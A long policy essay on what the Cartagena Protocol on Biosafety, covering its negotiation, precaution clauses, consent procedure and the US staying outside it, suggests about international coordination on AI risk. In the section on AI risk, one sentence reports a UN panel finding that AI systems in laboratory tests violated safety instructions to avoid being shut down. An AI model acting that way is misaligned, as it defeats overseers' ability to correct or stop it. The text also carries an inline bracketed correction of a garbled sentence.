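# What the international biosafety regime predicts for global coordination on AI risk

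## Biosafety rules, AI rules and how one can inform a forecast of the other

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty that sets rules for moving live genetically modified organisms (GMOs) across borders. GMOs are organisms whose genetic material scientists have altered in the laboratory. Governments adopted the protocol in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty on protecting nature, and it took effect in September 2003. The rules are based on precaution, the idea that a government may act against a threat of serious harm before scientists agree on how large the threat is. Tsioumani (2021) counts over 170 parties in *Biosafety*, a short history for the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The United States, the leading developer of the technology, never joined.

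AI policy may be heading for a similar arrangement. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most of the world's governments could therefore join an AI treaty without the one or two that matter most. The biosafety regime has operated in that situation for more than two decades. The question is how much of what happened to GMOs, both in the countries that adopted precautionary rules and in their trade with other countries, is likely to happen with AI.

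Nuclear technology is the more common precedent for AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it and collects the standard objections. Private industry leads AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on, and there is no shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. GM crops are closer to AI in both respects, since companies developed and sold them and no single disaster settled the argument about their risks. Other objections to the nuclear analogy also apply to GM crops. Seed, like uranium, is a physical good that customs officers can stop, and plant breeding never moved as fast as AI.

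### GM crops and what people feared

Farmers have crossed related plants for millennia. Genetic engineering, based on techniques published in the 1970s, lets laboratories move DNA from one species into another and so make combinations that would never arise naturally. An early success was human insulin made by engineered microbes, on sale from the 1980s. The first GM food for people, a tomato called Flavr Savr that was altered to keep longer, reached American shops in 1994 but failed commercially. Two crops that soon followed did much better and, as Tsioumani recounts, set off the global debate. Bt cotton makes its own insecticide against a common pest. Roundup Ready soybeans survive the herbicide glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

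GM crop growing has stayed concentrated in a few crops and countries. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* puts the 2024 total at more than 209 million hectares, about half of it soybean and a third maize, with most of the rest cotton and canola. The United States planted 35.9% of the area, Brazil 32.4% and Argentina 11.4%. Those figures come from the consultancy AgbioInvestor, which counted a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. ISAAA (2026), an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, gives a higher 2024 figure for the United States, 79.9 million hectares compared with AgbioInvestor's 75.4 million.

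Scientists worried about genetic engineering before anyone had a product to sell. In 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on the first safety guidelines for it. Ecologists later asked whether insect-killing crops would also harm useful insects, and whether modified genes would pass to wild relatives. Nobody could recall a GMO once it had spread. Critics also raised the risks of unexpected toxins, new allergens and antibiotic resistance. Some feared that a handful of companies would gain control of the world's food supply and that this would harm smallholders in poor countries. Defenders pointed to the prospect of higher yields, better nutrition and less need for herbicides and fertiliser.

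The fear of economic dependence matters for forecasting because safety tests cannot resolve it. A government that dislikes depending on foreign seed companies may keep refusing a crop after its own scientists have cleared it, and may still publicly record the refusal as a safety decision. AI raises the same kind of worry about dependence on a few foreign firms.

### What "biosafety" covers

Scientists use the word "biosafety" broadly. Tsioumani's brief opens with a pharmacologist working on an influenza virus and an agronomist among GM soybeans, both of whom are practising biosafety. The treaty sense is narrower. It covers the effects of GMOs on nature and human health, above all when they cross a border, and has little to do with keeping a virus inside a laboratory.

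Biological weapons fall under a separate agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. It is an arms control treaty, and Hatz lists it among the agreements that researchers consult when they think about military AI. Biosafety and weapons control are easy to confuse because people who work on AI safety often talk about biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is a serious problem, but we can learn little about it from the history of GM maize. The Protocol is useful as a record of how governments behave when a disputed commercial technology arrives from abroad.

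### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has many wordings. In the weak form, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The usual example is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under it, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against that damage. A regulator who accepts Principle 15 still has to decide which threats are serious and which measures are worth their cost, and may well approve the product. The Protocol builds on the Rio wording and lets an importing country refuse a GMO when the evidence about its effects is insufficient.

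The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the product is safe. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), its best-known text, came out of a January 1998 meeting in Racine, Wisconsin, and places the burden on whoever proposes an activity instead of on the public. For AI, the nearest equivalent is what Hatz calls "affirmative safety", an idea from nuclear regulation. A developer would have to demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance, and a regulator who was undecided would have to refuse approval.

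The two forms can differ less in practice than on paper. If a law only permits caution, but the regulator can always ask for another study, the applicant in effect bears the burden of proof.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has called the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague". He also finds it incoherent, because blocking a technology can harm the people it would have helped. The University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped applies his criticism to AI and concludes that precaution adds no certainty to the weighing of risks and benefits. The charge of incoherence seems to me fair against the strong form of the principle. It applies much less to the weak form, which only rules out one bad reason for waiting.

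[Correction: the second-to-last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Sunstein's second complaint is a fair one against the strong form."]

Both forms have already entered the debate on AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal case that the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties recognise, also bears on AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a cautious approach to work that could lead toward superintelligence until adequate safety and controllability exist. This recommendation leans toward the strong form, though it does not specify who would have to prove that these conditions had been met. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Regulators of GM crops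 faced much the same choice in the 1990s.

### AI risk and the bodies that deal with it

"AI risk" here means misuse, accidents and loss of control involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Misuse is using a model for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Accidents are unintended failures, such as flawed code or misleading medical advice. Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The evidence for these risks is uneven. The World Internet Conference finds many recorded incidents of misuse, but its evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for controlling highly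 autonomous systems are lacking. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the panel's assessment and the report's are not wholly independent.

The international bodies do different jobs. The UN panel, 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, assesses evidence and makes no policy recommendations. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States took part in its first session at working level. A network of national institutes runs joint tests of models. Smaller clubs include the G7 and Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips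 and minerals. The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, rests on an agreement signed by 29 countries, including China, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Protocol gives a country importing GM seed a right to notice and a chance to refuse before the first shipment, and none of these bodies gives countries an equivalent for AI.

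### From a case to a forecast

Forecasting AI coordination from the biosafety record takes three steps: describing a dynamic in that record in terms general enough that it could recur, stating the conditions that produced it, and checking whether those conditions hold for AI now or probably will.

In late 2002, food shortages threatened up to 13 million people in seven southern African countries, and the United States sent maize, 75% of which may have been genetically modified. It arrived as whole grain, which farmers could plant. Tsioumani reports that Lesotho and Swaziland accepted it, while Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe said they would take it if it was milled first. Zambia turned it down, partly to protect its farm exports to Europe, which had strict rules on GMOs.

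In this dynamic, a poor country refuses a technology because accepting it might bring penalties under a rich customer's rules. At least three conditions contributed to Zambia's refusal: the grain could spread once inside the country, Zambia sold farm goods to a strict market, and its government could stop the shipment. The refusal did not depend on a binding Protocol, since the treaty did not take effect until the following year.

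AI meets the conditions only in part. The first holds for some of the industry, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot be recalled after release. The second looks weak, because a Zambian bank's use of an American chatbot does not make Zambian maize harder to sell in Europe. The third is doubtful for software that arrives over the internet, so the episode gives little reason to expect governments to refuse AI on these grounds. That doesn't mean they will welcome it. A missing condition removes only one argument for expecting refusal, and governments may refuse AI for reasons that never arose with maize.

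### What one precedent can support

Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about reasoning from a sample of one. Nobody can observe whether GM crops would have reached farmers sooner in the 2000s without the Protocol. Dividing the record into seven cases helps less than it might appear to, because the cases are not independent. They involve many of the same crops and companies, and the European market influenced several of them.

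The selection of cases is also a problem. Long, public delays like those in India and Kenya attract attention. But Brazil is also a party to the Protocol, and it planted 67.9 million hectares of GM crops in 2024, nearly as much as the United States. A forecast based only on the famous delays would overestimate how often treaty members have such delays.

Hatz is more hopeful about analogies than these problems might suggest. Writers in the nuclear literature use them to supply a vocabulary, warn against approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals thinkable, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. A warning can be useful even if the feared outcome is unlikely, but forecasting requires estimating how likely the outcome is, and an analogy can support that estimate only if the same causes operate in both cases.

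The choice of precedent also shapes the forecast. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies for AI and stresses that several are always available, each favouring different policies. It cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned toward law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health-style ones. A majority in both groups still favoured law and order. LawAI also notes that early debates about nanotechnology drew on both asbestos and GMOs. Regulators acted too late on asbestos, whereas many people who consider GM crops safe believe regulators held back a useful product. A forecast that starts from the Protocol is likely to give more attention to the harm from delaying useful products than one that starts from asbestos, even if both authors check their conditions with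 equal care.

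## The Cartagena Protocol and its precaution clauses

Diplomats were discussing a biosafety treaty before farmers grew GM crops commercially. Falkner (2000), in *Regulating biotech trade*, traces the idea to the 1980s. Most countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America lacked the scientists and laws to judge the technology, and they hoped a treaty would bring money and expertise. European governments, which soon had rules of their own, were sympathetic. The area planted with GM crops then grew from 1.7 million hectares worldwide in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, and the plan to help poor countries became a trade dispute between the United States and Europe.

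### The negotiation, 1996 to 2000

A working group under the Convention on Biological Diversity first met in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 1996 and had until the end of 1998 to produce a treaty. After five meetings, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000), 13 of the draft's 40 articles were still entirely in brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. The convention's members extended the deadline to early 1999 and called a final meeting in Cartagena, Colombia.

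Five blocs emerged in the negotiations, and *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Cosbey and Burgiel, 2000) sets out what each wanted. The Miami Group consisted of the main exporters of GM seed and crops: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. The United States had never ratified the parent convention and attended as an observer, but it took a leading part. The group wanted to export without needing new permits, and it wanted World Trade Organization (WTO) rules to prevail in any conflict with the treaty. Most developing countries belonged to the Like-Minded Group, which wanted the treaty to cover every GMO, including grain imported as food, because farmers might plant it. They also feared that foreign companies would use their countries as a testing ground for field trials.

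After mad cow disease and a scandal over dioxin in chicken, the EU's public no longer trusted assurances about food. In the talks, the EU pressed for strong wording on precaution and clear labelling, though it accepted that grain might need lighter rules than seed. Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland formed a Compromise Group to draft middle positions. The Central and Eastern European countries usually sided with the EU or the Like-Minded Group.

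Ten days of talks in February 1999 ended without a treaty. Grain was a major obstacle because the draft excluded it, which the Like-Minded Group would not accept. According to the Third World Network, a campaign group that favoured a strict treaty, the EU offered to include grain but settle the details after the treaty took effect, and the Miami Group refused. In the closing session, the EU made a proposal that included amendments from the Like-Minded Group and had the support of the two remaining blocs (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Sixth Meeting of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety*, 1999). Canada, speaking for the Miami Group, asked to suspend the meeting instead. Falkner sums up the American position as "no deal is better than a bad one". Chee, in *US behind collapse of Cartagena biosafety talks*, accuses the United States of leading an attack on the negotiations.

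The politics had changed when delegates met again, in Montreal in January 2000. A WTO conference in Seattle had collapsed two months earlier amid public protest, and Cosbey and Burgiel think governments did not want to block an environmental treaty for the sake of trade so soon afterwards. Canada, Japan and the United States had also proposed taking up biotechnology inside the WTO, which gave supporters of a strong treaty a reason to settle quickly. Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who chaired the talks, sat two spokespeople from each bloc at a round table and used a bag of coloured stuffed animals to decide who spoke first.

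On the second-to-last day, the Miami Group tried to reopen articles that the blocs had already settled, and the other blocs refused. Delegates adopted the treaty at 4:50 in the morning on 29 January. The last issue they settled was the paperwork for grain shipments, although some had expected it to be precaution. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin pointed out that countries could interpret vague wording on precaution later, whereas the cost of paperwork was immediate.

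### What each side gained

The Miami Group kept grain, which makes up the vast majority of trade in GMOs, out of the treaty's consent procedure. It also got a sentence into the treaty preserving countries' existing rights under trade law. Shipping papers for grain would only have to state that a cargo "may contain" GMOs, and more detailed requirements were left for later.

The EU got precaution into the working articles, although the Miami Group had tried to confine it to the preamble, the statement of objectives and the annex on risk assessment. In a memorandum on signing the treaty, the European Commission (2000) reported that the EU had reached all its main objectives. Falkner's more modest assessment is that the treaty added little to Europe's own rules but gave them international legitimacy.

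Developing countries gained the right to receive notice of GM seed and to refuse it, and permission to weigh some social and economic effects. They failed to get the consent procedure to cover all GMOs, or the treaty to cover products made from them, such as oil from GM soybeans. They received promises to cooperate and keep negotiating on funding and on liability for damage. An African minister summed up the result with a Ugandan saying, "If you are destined to die, and you become lame, you are lucky," according to Lim in *The core issues in the Biosafety Protocol*.

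Helmuth (2000), writing in *Science*, noted that supporters and critics of biotechnology both claimed victory, and suggested that ambiguous wording helped make the compromise possible. This fits the record, since delegates chose wording on precaution and trade law that each side could read in its own way, and left its interpretation to whoever had to apply it.

### How a country decides on a seed shipment

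The consent procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of a GMO that will go into the environment. The full text, in the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), uses the term "living modified organism" (LMO), which excludes processed goods like flour. The procedure also exempts most medicines for people, GMOs passing through a country, GMOs for use in sealed facilities and any that the parties jointly declare unlikely to do harm.

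If a Brazilian company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed in an African country where nobody has grown it, and both countries are parties to the Protocol, Article 8 requires Brazil to notify the importing country's biosafety authority in writing or make the company do so. The notification must describe the inserted gene, the parent plant and the habitats where the new plant might persist. It must also include an existing risk assessment, the seed's legal status in Brazil and, if Brazil has banned it, the reasons. Brazilian law must require the company's information to be accurate.

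If the file arrives on 1 March, the authority has 90 days, until 30 May, to acknowledge it. In its reply, the authority says whether the file looks complete and whether it will follow the Protocol's procedure or a national one consistent with the Protocol. Within the same 90 days, it tells the company whether it must wait for written consent or may ship without it after at least 90 more days.

Article 15 requires a risk assessment before any decision, and Annex III sets out the method. The assessors identify what is new about the plant, in this case an insecticide in its tissues. They estimate how likely it is to cause harm, for example by killing insects that are not pests, and how bad the harm would be. They then estimate the overall risk and advise whether the country can accept or manage it. They compare the seed with ordinary maize in the same surroundings, so it does not have to be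 free of all risk. Assessors who remain unsure can ask for more data, or propose safeguards and monitoring. The importing country may make the exporter carry out the assessment and pay for it.

The authority must make its final decision within 270 days of receiving the file, by 26 November. It can approve the seed, with or without conditions, or refuse it. It can also ask for more information or extend the deadline by a stated period. It must give reasons for anything except unconditional approval.

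Days spent waiting for information the authority has requested do not count toward the deadline. If the authority asks for local field data on 1 August and the company delivers them on the following 1 April, the deadline moves 243 days later, to 27 July of the second year. Article 10 sets no limit on the number of such requests or on the length of an extension.

If that deadline passes without an answer, the company may not ship, because silence does not count as consent. The company can ask the authority to review a decision when circumstances or the evidence change, and the authority must reply within 90 days, but if the authority never decides, there is no decision to review. An overworked or reluctant regulator can therefore keep a product out without refusing it or giving reasons. A country that wants to avoid this can exempt particular GMOs in advance under Article 13, or let companies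 ship at the same time as they give notice.

The United States never joined the Cartagena Protocol, so an American company selling genetically modified seed abroad must follow the importing country's law, but the treaty imposes no duties on the exporting side.

### The lighter track for grain

Bulk grain falls under Article 11, which covers GMOs for food, animal feed or processing. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must tell the other parties through the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online register.

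| | Seed for planting | Grain for food, feed or processing |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A planned first shipment to a particular country | A country's approval of the crop for domestic use |
| Who gives notice | The exporting country or the company, before shipping | The approving country, within 15 days of its decision |
| How the importer decides | Under Article 10 or a national procedure consistent with the Protocol | Under national law; a developing country without such a law may declare that it will use Annex III and decide within 270 days |
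| What silence means | No consent | Neither consent nor refusal, unless the importing country has specified otherwise |
| Shipping papers | Identity and traits of the GMO, handling rules, a declaration that the shipment complies | A statement that the cargo "may contain" GMOs and is not for planting, with a contact point |

Cosbey and Burgiel point out that the grain track moves the first responsibility from the exporter to the importer. A country that wants to control GM grain has to write and announce its rules before shipments arrive. This arrangement, which applies to most GM imports, is the harder one for a government with no biosafety law and few specialists.

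### The wording on precaution

The precaution clauses are Article 10.6, which covers seed, and Article 11.8, which covers grain. Their wording is nearly identical. When there is too little scientific information about the extent of a GMO's potential adverse effects, the lack of certainty "shall not prevent" an importing country from "taking a decision, as appropriate", to avoid or minimise those effects.

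Unlike Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, these clauses do not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measure to be cost-effective. An exporter could argue that both requirements still apply because Article 1 ties the whole treaty to Principle 15, and the text does not settle whether they do.

Delegates also dropped a proposed passage on reviewing precautionary measures when new evidence came in. Under Article 12, a country may revisit a decision at any time but has to respond only if the exporting side asks for a review, so a refusal made under uncertainty can stand indefinitely.

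Cosbey and Burgiel call this a strong version of precaution, while Falkner finds the definition imprecise. The clauses themselves are the weak form, since they do not require the exporter to prove safety. The surrounding procedure is closer to the strong form, because the exporter may have to produce and pay for the evidence, and the product cannot be imported until the regulator approves it. Under Annex III, assessors should not necessarily interpret a lack of scientific knowledge as a sign of danger or of safety.

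### Social effects, trade law and enforcement

Article 26 lets a country consider socio-economic effects, but only those that arise from a GMO's impact on biodiversity, especially the value of biodiversity to indigenous and local communities. The country must also respect its other international obligations. A government could cite the loss of traditional maize varieties that villagers depend on. Dependence on a foreign seed company is harder to raise under the article because it need not involve any change to biodiversity. This gives governments one more reason to record such objections as safety decisions.

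The preamble contains two conflicting statements about trade law. The first is that the Protocol does not change countries' rights and obligations under existing agreements, and the second is that this is "not intended to subordinate" the Protocol to them. The Miami Group wanted the first statement and the EU wanted the second, while the Like-Minded Group kept both out of the main text. Cosbey and Burgiel describe the outcome as postponing the conflict. They expected serious disputes to end up at the WTO, since an exporter could accept that a ban complied with the Protocol and still argue that it broke WTO rules.

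Article 20 sets up the Clearing-House, where parties announce grain approvals and must also post their biosafety laws, their final decisions and summaries of their risk assessments. A small country can therefore see how others judged the same seed. Falkner expected this to bring standards closer together, particularly in developing countries, though he also thought it would expose the disagreement between regulators in rich countries.

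Enforcement is mild. Article 34 provides for "cooperative procedures", including advice and assistance, for countries that break the rules. It lists no penalties, so a country that misses the 270-day deadline risks little. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compliance*, a decision from the parties' tenth meeting, still had to remind governments to name a contact point and an authority responsible for the Protocol. Without such an authority, an exporter has nobody to notify.

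Agreeing on liability rules took another decade. Comparable rules for hazardous waste had taken ten years to draft, so the Montreal delegates promised in Article 27 only to start a process and try to finish it within four years. That process led to the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol of 2010, under which governments must require whoever controls a GMO to deal with damage it causes to biodiversity after crossing a border. Countries must join the supplement separately, and Malta did so only in June 2025, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*.

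### Permission to refuse

None of these articles requires a country to reject a GMO. Article 10 lists approval as one possible decision, and Falkner stresses that the Protocol sets no global standard for judging a crop's effects on the environment. Governments may promote the trade or err on the side of caution, so two countries could receive the same information about the same maize, reach opposite decisions and both comply.

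However, Article 2 requires parties to ensure that people develop and use GMOs in ways that prevent or reduce risks to biodiversity, and Article 15 requires a risk assessment for every decision on seed. So a government needs a working regulatory system before it can properly approve anything under the Protocol. It can keep a product out without one, at least for a while, because not responding to a request has the same effect as refusing it. If membership slowed the spread of GM crops, the fact that approval requires more than refusal is a more plausible cause than the precaution clauses, which a government can choose not to use.

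By contrast, a company can usually offer a new AI model in a foreign country without first getting that country's consent, so a government that does nothing ends up accepting it. Copying the Protocol's precaution wording into an AI treaty would change little unless the treaty also required companies to get consent first.

### Has precaution entered international AI law?

The obvious place to look is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, according to Irish Tech News. Canada signed in February 2025, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe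 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records, and Uruguay followed in September, so half of the old Miami Group has now signed.

Signing the AI convention does not yet bind signatories to its terms. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and a further waiting period, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania's signature a month later brought the Council of Europe's count to 21 signatories (2026). The Dutch database's June list still showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

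The convention has a chapter on managing risks and impacts, but it has no counterpart to Article 10.6 and gives countries no right to advance notice of a foreign AI system. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticises it for not specifically addressing the risk of human extinction, and quotes an official commentary that describes its principles as purposefully general. Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. Ukraine, for example, has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" for them, an option that the Dutch Treaty Database traces to Article 3 of the convention. Private companies build most frontier AI, so this choice applies to much of the activity that a precautionary rule would need to cover.

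A large bloc of importing countries, the Like-Minded Group, backed the Protocol's precaution clauses, as did Europe, a rich market that already had similar rules. Exporters could tolerate the clauses partly because the consent procedure didn't cover most of their trade. Europe has also moved early on AI regulation, but most signatories of the AI convention are European, and no bloc like the Like-Minded Group backs it.

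### The argument that a duty already exists

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI development even without a new treaty and before scientists agree on the size of the danger. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, it says, but experts generally agree that the probability is above zero, and the harm would be irreversible. The article treats precaution as a general principle of international law, which binds states whether or not a specific treaty mentions it, and holds that the principle now covers threats to humanity's existence. It bases the obligation to regulate on this principle combined with the right to life in human rights law, under which states must protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them.

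The claim that precaution is a principle of general international law is open to challenge. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution had that status and called the matter "less than clear". Cosbey and Burgiel thought the Protocol had made it clearer. The negotiations give some reason for doubt. Exporting countries fought to keep precaution out of the working articles, and the final text uses their preferred term, precautionary "approach", and never "principle". They had little to gain from that fight if they believed the principle already bound them. A defender could answer that countries often resist writing down duties they already have, and that the law has developed since 2000. The article itself concedes that the principle's exact legal contours are still disputed.

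A second difficulty is that the Protocol's precaution clauses allow a government to act, while the argument about AI depends on a principle that compels it to. Article 2 of the Protocol comes closer, with its general duty to prevent or reduce risks, but that duty is loose enough that both Brazil, which grows GM crops widely, and countries that grow none can meet it. A government could claim to have met a similar duty on AI by passing a modest transparency law. The Protocol's drafters needed detailed articles and annexes to turn precaution into steps an official could follow, and no such procedure exists for extinction risk.

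A threshold of any probability above zero is also too low, because no developer can prove that a technology carries zero risk. The argument for caution has to rest mostly on the severity of extinction. That is a reasonable basis, but governments would still have to decide how much evidence justifies which restriction, and they disagree about that.

Judging by the biosafety record, precaution in a future AI treaty would most likely take the form of a permissive clause. Governments that disagree about a technology can more easily agree to let each other refuse it than to restrict it at home. Such a clause might help a country keep out a chatbot it considers unsafe for children. It would offer much less protection against a loss of control over AI, because a country that refuses a dangerous model can still be harmed if another country builds it.

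## The United States outside the treaty

The United States was ineligible to join the Cartagena Protocol and never formally rejected it. Under Article 32 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a country can become a party to a protocol only if it already belongs to the convention or joins both at once, and the US Senate has never voted on the convention.

### A treaty that never reached a vote

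President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the convention at the 1992 Earth Summit. His State Department objected to the treaty's wording on patents, biotechnology and money for poor countries. The U.S. Senate's *Convention on Biological Diversity* (1993) records that Bill Clinton signed it on 4 June 1993 and sent it to the Senate that November. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

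The prospects for ratification looked good at first. Clinton's officials attached seven "understandings" setting out how the United States would interpret the disputed clauses, and the drug and biotechnology industries dropped their opposition. The Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty in July 1994. Its chairman, Claiborne Pell (1994), told the Senate in his speech *Convention on Biological Diversity* that the committee had voted 16 to 3 and that no witness had testified against ratification.

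On 5 August, 35 senators asked the majority leader to delay. They had enough votes to defeat the treaty, since 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. Kay Bailey Hutchison (1994), in *Opposing Consideration of the Convention on Bio-Diversity*, called the treaty a "blank check" because later conferences would settle the funding and voting rules and might add protocols without sending them back to the Senate. Senators from western states feared new limits on grazing and private land. Pell found some of the objections bizarre, including a claim that the treaty would force Americans to worship nature. The State Department answered the letter within three days. Several interest groups then withdrew their objections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Diversity Treaty* (1995), but too little of the session remained for a vote.

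India reportedly told American officials in 1995 that it would try to cut off US access to biological resources in the developing world if the United States did not ratify the convention. The Senate still took no action. Every other member of the United Nations has since joined it.

Opponents also argued that the United States would lose little by waiting. It could attend the first conference as an observer, and Senator Jesse Helms pointed out that it planned to contribute $420 million over five years. He said other countries would hear its voice "loud and clear". Senator Larry Craig mentioned an argument that American negotiators would be in a stronger position if the Senate had not yet ratified the treaty.

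Ratifying the convention would probably not have brought the United States into the Protocol. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade association, accepted ratification in 1994 but asked the Senate to make sure the government would oppose any biosafety protocol. The U.S. Council for International Business wrote that there was "no need" for one. Canada, Argentina and Australia belong to the convention but have stayed out of the Protocol. Article 32 prevented the United States from joining without ratifying the convention, but it would not have wanted to join anyway, probably because it was the largest exporter.

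### Influence without a vote

American diplomats worked through the Miami Group of exporting countries, whose other five members belonged to the convention and could speak and object as full participants. The Congressional Research Service's *Biosafety Protocol for Genetically Modified Organisms*, updated in January 2001, reports that many in the Clinton administration thought American action had been key to protecting US interests in the draft, but acknowledged that being outside the convention limited their influence. The exemption of grain from the consent procedure suggests the limit was not severe, at least while the country had allies with votes.

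After the treaty was finished, the United States helped prepare for its entry into force and planned to observe the first Meeting of the Parties, in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2003). That meeting was due to take up the paperwork requirements for grain shipments, which the negotiators had left unfinished in Montreal.

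Four months before the first meeting of the Protocol's parties, the United States and Canada agreed their own documentation rules with Mexico, a party to the Protocol and a major customer for American maize. Under *Documentation Requirements for Living Modified Organisms for Food or Feed*, exporters would put the "may contain" statement on the commercial invoice. They could leave it off if the exporting country sold no GM variety of the crop, or if buyer and seller had agreed by contract that the cargo was non-GM and at least 95% of it was. A 10,000-tonne cargo of "non-GM" maize could therefore include up to 500 tonnes of GM grain without the statement. The arrangement ran for two years and left each country free to decide what to import.

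Lim Li Lin and Lim Li Ching criticized the deal in the Third World Network's *Trilateral Agreement a Pre-emptive Strike by Exporting Countries* (2004). They argued that it was an attempt to spread the exporters' rules before the parties could write their own, and that it left importing countries to do the testing. The exporters' earlier actions support the first criticism. They had met twice in 2003 to draft a model agreement, and Canada had approached Japan, China, South Korea and Egypt as well as Mexico.

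The tactic had limited success. The Kuala Lumpur meeting urged governments to require more detail, including the names and identity codes of the GMOs in a cargo. Crosfield's *GMO exports must be identified* reported that in March 2006 the parties agreed that shipments must identify any GMOs known to be present. The United States had no vote on that decision, but American exporters had to comply wherever an importing country applied it.

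The United States sent more than three dozen officials to the parent convention's 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia. Brenda Mallory, who chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality, told Vox that being outside was "terrible" but that other delegations were listening. The National Wildlife Federation's *UN Biodiversity Conference COP16 Marks Major Wins for Indigenous Peoples* (2025) also credits the large delegations from American environmental groups with influence. Mallory was defending her government's role and the federation is an American advocacy group, so both have reason to rate that influence highly. The United States could not formally object to any decision in Cali. Stewart Patrick of the Council on Foreign Relations told Scientific American that its absence from the convention makes it look like a "fair-weather partner" on the environment more broadly.

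### The other exporters that stayed out

The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) showed 173 parties in July 2026, including the European Union. Uruguay is the only party that belonged to the Miami Group. The signature dates below come from Verdragenbank's *Cartegena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, a page of the Dutch Treaty Database.

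| Country | Signed the Protocol | Became a party |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
| Australia | No | No |
| Argentina | May 2000 | No |
| Chile | May 2000 | No |
| Canada | April 2001 | No |
| Uruguay | June 2001 | January 2012 |
| Paraguay | May 2001 | June 2004 |
| Brazil | No, joined directly | February 2004 |

Two countries outside the Protocol, the United States and Argentina, planted nearly half of the world's GM crop area in 2024. Brazil, the second-largest grower, is the main exception among large exporters. It took part in the exporters' 2003 talks on paperwork and joined the Protocol soon afterwards, which gave large exporters at least one vote.

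### What American absence changed

The Protocol has no penalty for countries that stay out. Article 24 allows trade in GMOs between parties and non-parties if it is "consistent with the objective" of the treaty, and lets parties make separate agreements with non-parties. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, by contrast, restricts trade with non-parties, which gives them a reason to join.

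In 2004 the parties adopted guidance on applying Article 24 (Convention on Biological Diversity, *MOP 1 Decision BS-I/11*). A party importing from a non-party should apply its own biosafety law, the Protocol's consent procedure or something comparable. A party exporting to a non-party should still give notice and make sure someone assesses the risks. The guidance could only encourage non-parties to follow the Protocol's rules and post information in the Clearing-House.

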